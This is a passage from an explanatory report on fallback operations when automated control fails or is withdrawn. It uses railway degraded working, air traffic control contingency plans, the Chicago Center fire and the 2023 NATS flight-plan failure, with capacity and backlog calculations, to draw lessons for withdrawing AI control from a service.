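| Two 5 km sections | 6.25 | 9.6 | 48 minutes |
| One 10 km section, one-minute messages | 8.5 | 7.1 | 7 minutes |

Dividing the section increases capacity by 60% but more than triples the time spent on messages, because there are more trains and each needs two authorities. A signaller who spends 48 minutes of every hour on messages has little time for a second fault or for trains in the other direction, so staff workload may limit the fallback before track capacity does. ORR reports that Network Rail, which runs Britain's main-line track and signals, has sometimes merged control-room workstations and left a signaller with an unmanageable workload, partly because mental workload is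 hard to measure.

### Britain's attempt to speed up the fallback

Setting up degraded working so that the six trains an hour can run typically takes three hours, according to Rail Engineer's *Combatting signalling failures* (2020), and much of that time goes on getting people to the site. Modern equipment can lengthen the delay because local technicians may not understand the fault and have to call in the supplier's specialists. One failure between Cheadle Hulme and Crewe closed the line for three days.

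Network Rail and RSSB wanted to cut the three hours to 15–20 minutes with a Degraded Mode Working System (DMWS). It would be an electronic version of the existing manual method, in which staff check the points and give drivers paper authority to pass red signals. After a failure, the signaller would activate DMWS for the affected area. Trackside boxes would report the position of the points, independently of the failed signalling, and disconnect them from the interlocking so that nothing could move them. Once satisfied that the route was safe, the signaller would send an authority to the train's cab radio screen, naming the signals where the authority began and ended. The signaller and driver would then speak to confirm that they understood it the same way.

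As the train moved, satellite positioning would count down the distance left. The first train could cross points at no more than 15 mph. Later trains could run at up to 50 mph, nearly the same as the 80 km/h in the capacity example. An alarm would alert both the signaller and the driver if a train overran its authority. DMWS would not monitor level crossings, so the signaller would still have to check whether they were working.

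The designers had hoped that DMWS could also move points that were set the wrong way, but they dropped the idea because it would have required a higher safety rating and made the system unaffordable. For any backup to an AI system, it is probably also far cheaper to prove the safety of equipment that only observes and reports than of equipment that can act.

They also had to avoid a common-mode failure. DMWS relied on the railway's own radio network, and a cut cable that disables the signals might also disable the nearest radio mast. Rail Engineer's *An update on Network Rail and RSSB's COMPASS* (2017), which uses the project's earlier name, describes a secondary connection over the public mobile network to guard against this.

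The line with 20 trains an hour would normally carry 100 trains in five hours. If a failure lasted that long, a three-hour set-up would leave two hours at six trains an hour, so only 12 would run. If DMWS took 20 minutes to set up and then carried the same six an hour, 28 would run. The line would still lose nearly three-quarters of its trains, because a quicker start doesn't raise the limit on block working.

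The business case for the Degraded Mode Working System (DMWS) looked reasonable. Rail Engineer reported in 2020 that Network Rail considered a quarter of its infrastructure suitable for it and expected to use it about 200 times a year. Rail Technical Strategy's *Degraded Mode Working System (DMWS)* (2020) estimated that it could save up to 25% of the annual cost of signalling failures on the routes that had it. If each use saved about two hours and 40 minutes, 200 uses would avoid more than 500 hours of blocked line a year.

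DMWS appears never to have entered service. Engineers demonstrated the concept in 2018 on a test track near Hertford. The track had no points, so they planned to link it to real ones at a training centre in Walsall. A trial on the main line between Castle Cary and Westbury was due towards the end of 2022. Test trains were to run at night through a staged failure, so the trial would have shown little about how signallers cope with DMWS on a busy morning. But Rail Technical Strategy's *Optimised train operations progress update* (2023) records that plans for a "track-only" trial were cancelled because of funding constraints, and it lists no progress towards a deployment plan. RSSB's undated page *Degraded Mode Working System Sub-group* still lists an operational trial as the group's next task. In 2025 ORR welcomed the development of technology to assist degraded working but named no system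 in use.

Other Network Rail projects have stalled in similar ways. ORR's *Technology Adoption Case Studies* (2022) examined seven of them, not including DMWS, and found that teams had made decisions that were reasonable individually but conflicted with one another. A fallback system may be especially easy to cut, because nobody notices its absence when trains are running normally. The three-hour figure is therefore a better planning assumption than the 15–20 minutes, which is still a design target.

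### When the fallback causes the accident

Block working keeps trains apart only if staff know where every train is when they begin using it. If each section of track holds at most one train at the start, and staff let a new one in only after the last has left, two trains can never share a section. But if a section already contains a train that nobody has noticed, staff can follow the rules and still let a second train in.

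That is roughly what happened on Shanghai's Line 10 on September 27, 2011. A power failure at one station disabled part of the signalling, and controllers changed to telephone block working, in which staff at neighbouring stations agree by telephone that the line between them is clear. The official investigation found that the controller had ordered the change without establishing the position of every train in the affected area. The duty officer at the receiving station then accepted another train without properly confirming that the line was empty. That train's driver saw a stationary train ahead and braked, but hit it at about 35 km/h. The collision injured more than 270 people.

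The signalling fault had already stopped trains safely, and the danger arose when staff restarted them. In an AI-run service, the equivalent of the unnoticed train might be a maintenance job that the AI approved an hour before it was withdrawn. Staff should therefore review the log of the AI's actions before issuing their own instructions.

The official lessons from a derailment at Bognor Regis, on England's south coast, include a warning that the interlocking may not protect a train once a signaller has given verbal permission to pass a red signal. Signallers should therefore check the route before giving that permission, using all the information they have, including the points indicators. Those who cover several locations need to stay familiar with each one, especially where the equipment behaves unexpectedly. The lessons also cover fatigue when managers change rosters at short notice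 because of staff shortages. Signallers learn from years of normal work to expect the interlocking to block a dangerous request, and making a request feels no different during degraded working, when the interlocking may not block it.

These two accidents show that the riskiest moments include the first movements after the changeover, when a growing queue of trains may put staff under pressure. The accidents can't show how often degraded working goes wrong, because nobody investigates the failures that staff handled well.

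### Washington takes away automatic driving

Washington's Metro is a closer parallel to a deliberate withdrawal of AI control, because its managers switched to manual driving on trains that could still run automatically. On June 22, 2009, a Red Line train under automatic control ran into the back of a stationary train near Fort Totten station, killing nine people. Federal investigators found that a track circuit had failed to detect the stationary train, so the control system treated an occupied stretch of track as empty. Railway engineers call this a *wrong-side failure*, a failure that leaves equipment in a dangerous state. The operator of the moving train seems to have applied the emergency brake, but too late.

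Metro then had operators drive all its trains by hand. This put a person who could see the track in charge of speed, but it didn't repair the faulty detection. The signalling still depended on track circuits, so a driver who received a false all-clear would have had only eyesight to rely on. Metro had stopped using the part that acted on the bad information but kept the part that produced it. A grid operator, for example, could make the same mistake with AI by disconnecting a program that dispatches power stations while staff continue to rely on the program's demand forecast.

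Metro could sustain manual driving as a fallback for years. It restored automatic driving on the Red Line in December 2024, more than fifteen years after the collision, and on its other lines during 2025. The Red Line has 27 stations. If manual driving added ten seconds at each, an end-to-end journey would take four and a half minutes longer and a round trip nine minutes longer. With a train every six minutes, Metro would need one or two extra trains to maintain the same frequency. Delays and extra trains on that scale are inconvenient but bearable, which may partly explain why the temporary measure lasted so long.

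### What depends on being able to stop

Much of the railway fallback works only because trains can stop and wait. The points operator may take an hour to arrive, but the train loses only time while it stands at a red signal. Block working limits the number of trains in a section by holding the others outside it. ETCS can respond to lost contact by braking. Returning to normal can also involve a stop. When a British train has been running on lineside signals because ETCS couldn't issue an authority, the signaller must arrange for it to stop at the first convenient opportunity before the driver switches back to ETCS.

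The Steps that rely on stopping would not work for an aircraft in flight, and a grid can use them only for the parts it can safely disconnect. The rest of the procedure doesn't need a stop. Any control room can name the person responsible for each piece of equipment, check the equipment's position independently, repeat important messages and log every change. It can also keep automatic protection separate from the system that drives or plans.

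Stopping trains doesn't always make a railway safer. In *On my radio*, Justin Willett of Network Rail describes a dispute over what drivers should do when the cab radio fails. After an incident in 2013, the drivers' union ASLEF said it would instruct its members to slow to 20 mph after any loss of radio. The regulator, ORR, thought this disproportionate. Willett points out that delays and speed restrictions also bring dangers, including more trains passing red signals, more assaults on staff and more falls.

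An industry group spent about 14 months working out a graduated response to radio failures. A train whose radio fails during a journey can continue for up to 75 miles, but a train with a known fault should not enter service. If the network loses its emergency group call over more than about 10 km, trains slow to 100 mph, and then to 60 mph if the failure lasts longer than four hours. The limit drops because the longer the failure lasts, the more likely it is that someone will need to make an emergency call.

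Staff don't always use a fallback rule, even when it is proportionate to the fault. On December 6, 2024, a fault stopped cab radios from registering their train numbers, although emergency calls still worked. The rules allowed trains to enter service in that condition, but train companies cancelled 552 of them, and delays totalled about 27,000 minutes. Willett concludes that most of the disruption was avoidable.

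## How does air traffic control reduce and transfer its services?

Controllers can't stop an aircraft in mid-air while they find out what has failed. When they lose equipment, they admit fewer aircraft, leave more space between them, and pass some or all of the airspace to another control room. An operator withdrawing AI control from a service that can't stop will probably need some version of all three. The failures below involved conventional equipment and, as far as is known, no AI.

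A flight across the United States normally passes through three kinds of facility. A tower controls aircraft on the runways and close to the airport. A terminal radar approach control facility, or TRACON, guides them as they climb away or descend. An en route center handles the long stretch in between, often across several states. Controllers hand each aircraft to the next facility at an agreed boundary, so neighbouring facilities routinely work together during normal operations.

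### From emergency to recovery

EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental organisation that coordinates air traffic across Europe, has a standard description of how a disruption unfolds. *EUROCONTROL Guidelines for Contingency Planning of Air Navigation Services (including Service Continuity)* (Amar and Lawrence, 2009) divides it into four phases. In the *emergency* phase, a sudden event has made traffic potentially unsafe, and controllers concentrate on containing the danger, if necessary by emptying the airspace. In *degraded mode*, they run a reduced service with faulty equipment, too few staff or procedures that no longer fit the situation. *Service continuity* begins when the disruption looks likely to last, and the provider starts an alternative service of an agreed quality, perhaps from another building. *Recovery* is the return to normal working.

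Safety is the priority in the first two phases, but business need matters more in the later ones. A provider could keep nearly all aircraft out of its airspace for a month without causing a collision, so whether to pay for a better fallback depends on what the lost flights are worth. *Service Continuity*, an article on the third phase, therefore includes a check for a business case and lists help from neighbouring providers among the options. Amar and Lawrence put the boundary between short and long outages at 48 hours.

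The phases don't have to come in this order. A degraded service can turn into an emergency, and a provider with enough notice can go straight from normal working to service continuity. A planned withdrawal of AI control would ideally do the same, but the notice has to be long enough to set up a fallback. Amar and Lawrence class even a predicted outage as unforeseen if the prediction came too late to put a suitable fallback in place. By this definition, if a regulator gives a control room 20 minutes to disconnect an AI system and the fallback takes two hours to set up, the control room faces an unforeseen outage.

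EUROCONTROL's guidelines are voluntary, but a 2017 EU regulation requires providers to have contingency plans for all their services, according to the *Overview of the EUR Region ATM Contingency Plan* from ICAO, the United Nations' civil aviation agency. Amar and Lawrence noted that under the rules in force in 2009, governments and providers decided what a plan contained, including how much traffic it had to carry. A provider could therefore have complied with a plan that kept everyone safe but cancelled nearly every flight.

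### Why aircraft in flight come first

Departing aircraft can wait at the gate, and each one that controllers admit makes the airspace take longer to clear. Suppose 60 aircraft are in a center's airspace when its equipment fails, and neighboring facilities can accept two a minute. If departures are held, the airspace is empty in 30 minutes. If one more aircraft enters every minute, the total falls by only one a minute, so clearing the airspace takes an hour and controllers rely for twice as long on equipment that has already failed once.

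An AI-run service may also have work in progress that can't safely wait. Its staff should finish that work or pass it on before they accept anything new, even if customers at the front of the queue complain.

### What losing radar costs

Radar shows a controller each aircraft's position, updated every few seconds. Without it, the controller relies on the positions and times that pilots report by radio, and has to estimate where each aircraft is between reports. If an estimate is off by three minutes, a fast jet is more than 20 miles from where the controller thinks it is, so the controller has to keep aircraft much farther apart.

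Take one route at one altitude, with every aircraft flying at 480 knots, which is eight nautical miles a minute. Suppose controllers keep aircraft five nautical miles apart with radar and ten minutes apart without it. Ten minutes at this speed is 80 nautical miles. In theory,

aircraft per hour = speed in knots / spacing in nautical miles,

which gives 480 / 5 = 96 with radar and 480 / 80 = 6 without it. The route has lost 94% of its theoretical throughput. These spacings are for illustration. The FAA's binding minima are in a separate order, *Air Traffic Control*, and depend on the equipment in use and on how fast each aircraft is flying.

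No route carries 96 aircraft an hour at one altitude, because neither the controllers nor the destination runways could handle that many. A route that normally carries 24 would still lose 75% of its traffic.

Changing to the wider spacing is harder than working at it. A 480-mile stretch takes an hour to fly, so at 24 aircraft an hour it contains 24 aircraft when the radar fails. At the wider spacing it has room for only six. The controller could fit in the other 18 by spreading the traffic over four altitudes, but would have to instruct the aircraft one at a time by radio while all of them keep moving. If other flights already occupy those altitudes, some aircraft must leave the route. An AI system that lets a service run with thinner margins would create the same difficulty, because when the AI was withdrawn, staff would have to widen the margins before the slower method could work.

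### Alert, limited and zero

American facilities must follow the FAA's *Air Traffic Control Operational Readiness and Contingency Planning* (order JO 1900.47G, 2024), which defines one precautionary warning and two declared levels of reduced service.

| Status | When a facility uses it |
|---|---|
| ATC-Alert | Service is normal, but the facility expects disruption or has lost a backup, so that one more failure could interrupt service |
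| ATC-Limited | One part of the facility has stopped while another still works; or its own staff are working from another site; or it has handed everything to staff elsewhere who routinely work that airspace |
| ATC-Zero | The facility can't provide its service from any location; or it has handed its service to staff who do not routinely work that airspace |

During ATC-Zero, a neighbouring facility may control all the aircraft that the affected facility normally handles. If a facility's own controllers move to another building nearby, the FAA classes the facility as only ATC-Limited, so it evidently treats unfamiliar staff as a bigger loss than an unfamiliar building. An operator planning to withdraw AI control could likewise check whether the people taking over routinely do the work. Dispatchers who have approved an AI's schedules for three years but never written one don't, so the operator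 shouldn't be reassured by a fully staffed control room.

The order lists common triggers for declaring either level, including losing radar, radio, telephones or power, having too few staff, evacuating the building, and losing critical automation. The last of these would cover an AI system if a facility couldn't provide its service without it. It probably wouldn't cover the FAA's scheduling adviser, SMART, because controllers can still separate aircraft without SMART.

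ATC-Alert is the easiest of the three to copy. A facility must send one whenever a single failure could stop its service, including when planned maintenance creates that risk, and its manager must then have the contingency plan reviewed. An AI-run service might send the equivalent when engineers take the older optimisation program offline for a week to upgrade it. The shift supervisor should know that nobody can safely withdraw the AI that week, even though it is working perfectly.

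A facility that declares ATC-Limited or ATC-Zero must also estimate how long it will take to restore service at the normal location. Level 1 means the time is uncertain, Level 2 less than a day, Level 3 between a day and a month, and Level 4 a month or longer. Most events start at Level 1 while staff investigate. The estimate matters to everyone helping, because a neighbouring facility can cover a few hours with overtime but needs a new roster to cover three weeks.

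### Agreeing the division of airspace beforehand

Each facility's plan names a *primary support facility*, normally one next to it or one that controls the airspace above. If the damaged facility can't make its own phone calls, the support facility notifies everyone else, assembles a crisis team on request, and coordinates the search for every aircraft in the affected airspace until another controller has taken over each one. Controllers on Shanghai's Line 10 skipped the equivalent step of locating every train.

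The support facility can also declare ATC-Zero for a neighbouring facility that has stopped communicating. It must first try to learn why by calling other telephone lines, contacting other organisations in the same building or, if practical, having FAA staff or the local police visit. AI-run services could use a similar rule, because others may report serious trouble in a control room before its own staff do.

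Until recently, the FAA's national command center was the primary support facility for every en route center. The FAA's *Flight Service Station (FSS) Operational Contingency Plan Requirements* (2026), an amendment of April 2026, now requires each center to choose another facility from its own support network. Centers that border foreign airspace must also agree with the neighboring country on routes that take aircraft around the affected area during ATC-Zero. The amendment expires in April 2027, and the FAA intends to incorporate it into the next edition of the order before then.

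If a plan transfers airspace, it must describe the boundaries, routes and altitudes in enough detail for every controller to know which part is theirs. If radar feeds or radio frequencies will also move, the plan must specify the control positions and maps so that technicians can check beforehand that the receiving facility can handle them. The managers of all the facilities involved must agree to their assigned procedures, reconfirm them each year, and keep a paper copy in the control room.

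Planners must first look for routes that another radar can cover. They may use routes without radar only if no workable alternative exists, and only once the facility has written the procedures and trained its staff in them. Controllers therefore may not improvise ten-minute spacing on the day. An operator who describes the fallback for an AI system as "manual working" should likewise be able to show written procedures and training records.

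The FAA also estimates the capability that its most important facilities would have during contingency operations, including all the en route centers and the towers and approach facilities that serve the busiest airports. The order calls this estimate a *contingency capability performance value*, and each facility determines it with FAA headquarters. Senior managers receive the previous year's values by June 30 each year. But the definition includes no unit, formula or minimum, and the 2026 amendment leaves it unchanged. As the order is written, a center could comply whether it planned to handle 80% of its normal traffic or 20%. An AI operator would do better to use a quantity that staff can test, such as flights or orders per hour.

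### The Chicago Center fire

The best-known transfer of airspace happened in September 2014, before the current order existed. *'ATC Zero'*, an account from AOPA, an American pilots' association, describes how Chicago's en route center lost its radar displays and radios shortly after 5 a.m. on September 26. According to investigators, a contract employee had cut the main communications lines in the basement and started a fire.

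Neighbouring centers and the Chicago TRACON divided the work. MPR News' *Mpls. air controllers pick up slack after Chicago fire* (2014) reports, from an FAA release, that several Chicago controllers went to work at the Minneapolis, Indianapolis, Cleveland and Kansas City centers. They knew the airspace, and those centers had working equipment. Flying's *The Chicago Air Traffic Control Fire* adds that the damage to the automation forced all the facilities to pass information manually. If passing one flight's details by telephone takes 30 seconds, 100 flights an hour would occupy one person for 50 minutes of each hour.

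Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and Chicago Center returned to full service on October 13, seventeen days after the fire. On the FAA's current scale, the outage would be ATC-Zero with a Level 3 restoration time.

Three days after the fire, an official of the controllers' union told the press that the neighbours' plan was "evolving and improving by the hour". The official meant this as praise, which the controllers probably deserved, but it also suggests that they were still working out much of the plan during the emergency. The FAA seems to have drawn the same conclusion. Carey reports in *FAA Deploys ATC 'Resiliency' Contingency Plans* that the agency began its effort to give contingency plans to hundreds of facilities after the fire.

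The fire was in some respects a favourable test, because the damage was confined to one building, neighbouring facilities' radar and radios still worked, and Chicago's controllers were free to travel.

### Two outages in 2026

On August 6, 2026, the Minneapolis center lost both radar and radio. The center oversees 330,000 square miles in nine states, according to ABC News' *Airspace shutdown over multiple states after massive ATC facility outage* (2026). FOX 9's *MSP ground stop leaves planes on tarmac after FAA equipment outage* reports that Minneapolis–St. Paul airport held its departures while some arrivals continued, and that the airport announced the fault resolved at about 4:20 p.m.

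The failure lasted about two hours. Aero Corner's *A Two-Hour Equipment Failure at One FAA Facility Grounded Flights* points out that no adjacent center can absorb another's full workload at short notice. This is consistent with what happened in Chicago, where the neighbouring centers had days to bring in controllers and rearrange the work. In the first hours of a failure, most of the relief has to come from holding aircraft on the ground. A transfer becomes worthwhile when the outage will last long enough to justify the effort of setting it up.

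The nationwide ground stop of November 13 was a harder test because the trouble also spread to most of the neighbouring centers. Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, reports that instability affected 17 of the 22 en route centers. An affected center that chose its support facility at random would have had a 76% chance (16 in 21) of picking another affected center. Even if the five unaffected centers had had spare staff, each would have had to support more than three others on average.

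L3Harris, the FAA's network contractor, attributes the flood of data to two incompatible types of router and says that moving one circuit from copper wire to fiber made the problem worse. L3Harris has an interest in blaming the routers, since another company made them, but the transport secretary, Sean Duffy, gave a consistent description the day after the outage. *Why a problem on the ground can affect flights thousands of miles* (Bohrer and D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that he spoke of more than 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. Replacing one section of wire at a remote site probably did not look like a threat to 17 centers, so a warning system based on one facility at a time could miss it.

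Duffy said that the aircraft already flying landed safely under well-known procedures. The disruption affected aircraft that hadn't yet left. EconoTimes' *FAA Network Instability Disrupts 17 Centers, Prompts Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) gives the FAA's count of about 12,462 cancellations that day, some of which had other causes.

Amar and Lawrence assume in their guidelines that a provider will choose fallbacks that are unlikely to fail at the same time as the normal service. In November the centers had separate buildings, staff and airspace, but they shared a telecommunications network, and its common-mode failure made the other kinds of separation much less useful.

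### Would an AI-run service have a neighbour?

A neighbouring service might be able to take over an AI-run service's work, but only if it can see that service's measurements and send commands to its equipment. Those connections take time to build and test. The neighbour must also have staff who can do the extra work, and it must not have lost its own AI for the same reason the first service did.

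If operators that share a model all had to withdraw it at once, they would be in the same position as the 17 centers. A neighbour that uses a different supplier's AI, or that has kept its older software running, would be more useful. A company with several regions could arrange this internally by using different systems in different regions, though it would pay for two systems and lose some of the benefit of a single plan.

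Local knowledge would be harder to transfer from an AI-run service than it was in Chicago. Controllers who moved to Cleveland or Kansas City took their years of experience with Chicago's airspace with them. In an AI-run service, much of this kind of knowledge may be in the model that the operator has just decided not to trust. The neighbour's model may be no substitute, because it was trained on a different network with different equipment and customers. Unless the service's staff have kept their own knowledge up to date, there may be nobody who can give the neighbour the local knowledge it needs.

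Spare staff may be scarce too. EconoTimes, citing the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reports that there were about 6% fewer air traffic controllers at the end of fiscal 2025 than in 2015, while flights rose by about 10% between 2015 and 2024. That is roughly 17% more flights per controller. If other industries use AI to run with fewer people, their operators will have fewer staff to help their neighbours, while the need for such help grows.

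ICAO sorts contingency plans into those a country can carry out with little effect on its neighbours, those that need two or more countries to coordinate, and those for a whole region. An AI operator could divide its own plans in a similar way. If its only plan relies on help from an unaffected neighbour, it has no plan for a flaw that affects everyone.

The FAA does not allow a tower to transfer its services to a TRACON or an en route center. If a tower has no other site to work from and doesn't plan to provide a service without one, its plan must state, "There is no planned alternate location." An AI operator with no other facility to take over its services should say so just as plainly in its plan, so that its managers know the whole fallback has to come from their own staff, simpler automation and a limit on demand.

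## How much work can people do by hand, and what happens to the backlog?

An operator that can't pass its work to a neighbour depends largely on its own staff, who may manage less than a tenth of what the automated system did. This is what happened in Britain on August 28, 2023, when the software that processes flight plans for air traffic control stopped for almost six hours. The software was not AI, but the case is useful because two investigations recorded how fast staff worked by hand, how long the stored data lasted and what a better fallback would have cost.

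### One flight plan and two identical systems

Controllers need to know each aircraft's type, speed and route before it reaches them. Airlines file this information as a flight plan with EUROCONTROL, which adds points along the route and sends the plan to each country concerned. In Britain, the plan goes to NATS, the company that runs the en route service. A NATS program picks out the British part of the route and passes it to the system that supplies controllers' screens.

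At 8:32 a.m. on a holiday Monday, one of the busiest days of the year, the program received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), written by a panel the regulator appointed, says the plan was valid. The program found the point where the flight would enter UK airspace and then looked for the point where it would leave. The first two candidates weren't in the airline's original plan, so the program tried the next one, Deauville in France, which has the code DVL. The original plan contained DVL as the code for Devil's Lake in North Dakota, so the flight appeared to leave UK airspace before entering it.

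The program couldn't resolve this, so it disconnected itself to avoid sending false data to controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan and disconnected itself too. Both had stopped within about 20 seconds. They had separate rooms, power supplies and data feeds but ran the same software, which made this a common-mode failure. NATS and the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, told the panel that the backup was mainly there for hardware faults. A backup that is a second copy of the same AI model similarly protects an operator against a broken server but not against a flaw in the model.

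Restarting the program didn't help because the message system that fed it kept the Paris plan at the front of the queue until the program acknowledged it. Each restart delivered the same plan and caused the same shutdown. After about four hours, NATS contacted the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft. Its engineers worked out within about 30 minutes that NATS needed to move the plan into a different queue.

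If the software had set aside that one plan at the start, staff would have had only a single plan to enter by hand. The 2018 version included a check that could have sent the plan to staff and carried on with the others, but Frequentis Comsoft left it out when it rewrote the software in 2021. NATS learned of the check only in June 2024. Before then, it had defended the complete shutdown by arguing that the program had no way to detect whether one plan was faulty or many. The panel thought the design should have isolated the faulty plan anyway, and the 2018 version suggests that this was feasible. Similarly, if staff can reject one doubtful output from an AI system and keep using the rest, they may not have to take over all its work.

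### Seven terminals and one printer

The program normally handled 700 to 800 plans an hour at busy times and about 900 at the peak. Staff could handle about 60 an hour by hand. They had seven terminals at the Swanwick control centre in southern England, so each plan occupied a terminal for about seven minutes. They normally used these terminals only for the few plans that the program rejected.

Both typing speed and equipment limited the manual work. NATS found in its investigation that all the incoming data reached the manual team through one terminal and one printer. The data also arrived in a different format from usual, so staff had to translate it as they typed. NATS had two more terminals at its Scottish centre, Prestwick, but the staff there were qualified only to make small amendments. Twenty extra typists at Swanwick would probably have spent much of the day waiting for the printer.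 An operator planning to withdraw AI control should therefore time the entire manual process with the equipment staff will have, because a headcount alone could greatly overstate how much work they can do.

Staff couldn't use all 60 plans an hour for new flights either, because they gave priority to aircraft already in the air, whose details kept changing. This left little time for aircraft still at the gate.

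### Why four hours of data lasted about two

The system behind the controllers' screens always stores the next four hours of flight plans, so when processing stopped at 8:32, controllers had plans for flights due up to 12:32. But NATS told the panel that it would have to restrict flights after about two hours, however much data it had stored.

The stored plans start to go out of date as soon as the updates stop, because aircraft leave late, change route or fly at a different height. Suppose a tenth of the remaining accurate plans go out of date each hour and nobody corrects them. After two hours 81% are still right, and after four hours only 66% are. The controller cannot tell from the screen which ones are wrong. Plans go out of date faster during a disruption, because airlines change them to avoid the delays.

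Restrictions also need time to work, since they can't hold back aircraft already in flight. To have fewer aircraft arriving at 12:32, NATS had to start holding departures at 11:00, about an hour and a half earlier. The time that a buffer really gives is therefore the smaller of two figures:

usable time = the smaller of (hours stored − hours needed for restrictions to work) and (hours until changes outrun the staff correcting them).

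For NATS, the first figure was about 2.5 hours and the second about two, so the buffer provided about two hours. Doubling the storage to eight hours would raise the first figure to about 6.5 hours but leave the second unchanged. NATS also concluded that storing more than four hours of data would bring little or no benefit.

On the day, some staff expected restrictions only towards the end of the four hours, while those running the air traffic operation were already planning for earlier ones. An AI system's last schedule or forecast is a similar buffer, and the withdrawal plan should state how far ahead that schedule or forecast runs and how long it stays usable.

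### From 360 flights an hour to 30

The first restriction, from 11:00 a.m., allowed 360 flights an hour across UK airspace. NATS put this at about 75% of expected demand, which implies demand of about 480 flights an hour. That is well below 800 plans an hour, probably because airlines often revise a plan and the program has to process each version. The limit fell to 60 flights an hour at 12:30 p.m., as the stored data ran out, and to 30 at 1 p.m.

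The last limit was half the number of plans staff could enter, because they also had to handle aircraft they couldn't hold back. The restrictions applied to departures from Europe and nearby countries. Most of the morning's flights from North America were already over the Atlantic, and neighbouring control centres kept announcing aircraft due within 30 to 40 minutes for which NATS had no current plan.

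Actual traffic exceeded the limits because, before the UK-wide limits ended at about 4:10 p.m., staff found and exempted 365 individual flights that controllers could safely accept. Investigators found no safety incident caused by the failure. Manual entry kept flying safe, as intended, but it could not keep most flights running.

### Calculating the backlog

If nobody restricts demand, work piles up at the rate by which arrivals exceed what staff can handle:

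backlog = (arrival rate − manual rate) × duration.

With 800 plans arriving each hour, 60 handled by hand and a four-hour failure, the backlog is (800 − 60) × 4 = 2,960 plans. The restored system then has to process new plans as well as old ones, so only its spare capacity reduces the backlog:

time to clear = backlog / (restored rate − arrival rate).

If the restored system handles 900 plans an hour while 800 new ones arrive, the backlog shrinks by 100 plans an hour. Clearing the 2,960 plans left over from a four-hour failure would take 29.6 hours.

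| Case | Backlog (plans) | Hours to clear |
|---|---|---|
| Four-hour failure, 60 an hour by hand | 2,960 | 29.6 |
| Staff work twice as fast (120 an hour) | 2,720 | 27.2 |
| Failure lasts two hours | 1,480 | 14.8 |
| Staff handle 80% of arrivals (640 an hour) | 640 | 6.4 |
| First case, but demand falls to 600 an hour afterwards | 2,960 | 9.9 |

Doubling the speed of manual work cuts the backlog by only 240 plans over four hours, as much as ending the failure 20 minutes sooner. When manual capacity is this small, speeding up the repair helps much more than speeding up manual work. Keeping demand down after the system returns also helps a great deal, because it triples the spare capacity in the last row.

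These figures are only an illustration. A backlog of 2,960 plans never built up, because NATS restricted flights and airlines cancelled them. The software could also handle more than 900 plans an hour, which was just its normal peak workload. Once NATS had restored the program, it processed the next four hours of plans in about nine minutes. The long clearance time applies to services that run close to their physical limits and cannot work through a queue at twenty times the normal speed.

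### Where the real backlog went

Airlines are such a service. About 5,600 flights used UK airspace that day, roughly a quarter fewer than NATS had forecast, and cancellations affected about 300,000 passengers. The plan-processing software was working again by 2:27 p.m. and NATS lifted the last restrictions at 6:03 p.m., but some passengers waited until the following weekend to complete their journeys.

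This follows from the backlog formula. Suppose an airline has 100,000 seats a day and normally fills 90% of them. Cancelling a quarter of one day's flights strands 22,500 people, and the 10,000 empty seats on each later day can carry them all in a little over two days. If the airline normally fills 95% of its seats, it strands 23,750 people and has only 5,000 empty seats a day, so it needs nearly five days. Both estimates are optimistic because they assume every empty seat is on the right route and aircraft and crews are where they should be.

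Some capacity went unused while passengers waited. At 8:30 that evening, Gatwick expected four arrivals an hour instead of the usual 20 or so. Airlines had already cancelled the others because nobody could tell them when the restrictions would end. At 12:45 p.m., less than two hours before the software was working again, Heathrow was asking airlines to cancel their UK, Irish and European flights until 6 p.m. NATS held its first conference call with airlines and airports more than three hours into the failure. Both told the panel that an earlier warning would have helped, even if the problem had then gone away, but NATS worried that such warnings could cause more disruption than they prevented.

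Restricting demand protected the controllers by moving the backlog to airports and airlines. Anyone planning to do the same after withdrawing an AI system needs to count the work still waiting with customers, who can face a week of disruption even when the control room's queue is empty.

### Would 200 more staff pay for themselves?

NATS estimated that it could reach 80% of automated capacity by hand, around the clock during the busiest seven months of the year, with about 200 more staff. The extra staff would cost £10.75m a year. The panel put the total cost of the failure at £75m to £100m, including about £65m for airlines.

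If the extra staff prevented all of that cost, they would pay for themselves with one such failure every seven to nine years (£75m or £100m divided by £10.75m). But 80% of the capacity would probably not prevent all of it, and the extra staff would be absent if the failure happened in winter.

| Assumption | Break-even if a failure costs £75m | Break-even if it costs £100m |
|---|---|---|
| Staff prevent the whole cost | One failure every 7.0 years | One every 9.3 years |
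| Staff prevent 80% of the cost | One every 5.6 years | One every 7.4 years |
| Same, but failures are as likely and as costly in all months | One every 3.3 years | One every 4.3 years |

The last row is probably too pessimistic, since a failure on a quiet day in February would cost less than one on a summer holiday. The program had run for almost five years when it failed, which is within the table's range. But one failure is far too little evidence to estimate a rate, and NATS has since corrected the fault that caused it. On cost alone, the case for the staff looks defensible.

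The safety objection is stronger. NATS expected that manual entry on this scale would produce more errors and an unacceptable risk. If staff made a serious mistake in one plan out of 100, they would make one every 100 minutes at 60 plans an hour, but one about every nine minutes at 640 plans an hour. Each mistake could mislead a controller about where an aircraft is going. The staff would also help with only one kind of failure, and would be no use if NATS lost its radar or radio.

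NATS had little financial reason to hire them. Its penalty for the delays was about £1.8m, so it would take six such failures a year for avoided penalties alone to cover £10.75m. Nearly all the benefit would go to airlines and passengers, which gives regulators a reason to take an interest in fallback capacity.

NATS could also have spent money on a quicker repair. The engineer with the right expertise was on call at home and took an hour and a half to reach Swanwick. Keeping engineers of that grade on site at all times would have required 102 more people and cost £11.5m to £16.9m a year. But NATS calculated that even without the journey, a solution would not have been found until 11:23 a.m., after NATS had decided on the first restrictions.

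NATS could have called the manufacturer sooner at almost no cost. The software was back in service an hour and 48 minutes after it did. If NATS had called at 9:06, when it first contacted its own specialist, and the fix had taken the same time, the software would have been back at 10:54, just before the restrictions began. This is a best case, because the engineers' earlier work had helped the manufacturer rule out other causes. Even so, it suggests that keeping an up-to-date list of suppliers' emergency contacts is better value than employing 200 typists.

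Quick repairs help much less when an operator withdraws an AI system deliberately. If the operator no longer trusts the supplier, the supplier's engineers can't resolve the problem in a few hours, and the system may be out of use for weeks. Any restriction on demand would be hard to tolerate for that long, and the losses could soon exceed those of a six-hour failure. The economic case for a capable fallback is then far stronger than it was for NATS, although simpler automation may be better value than a large manual team.

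### What NATS has changed since

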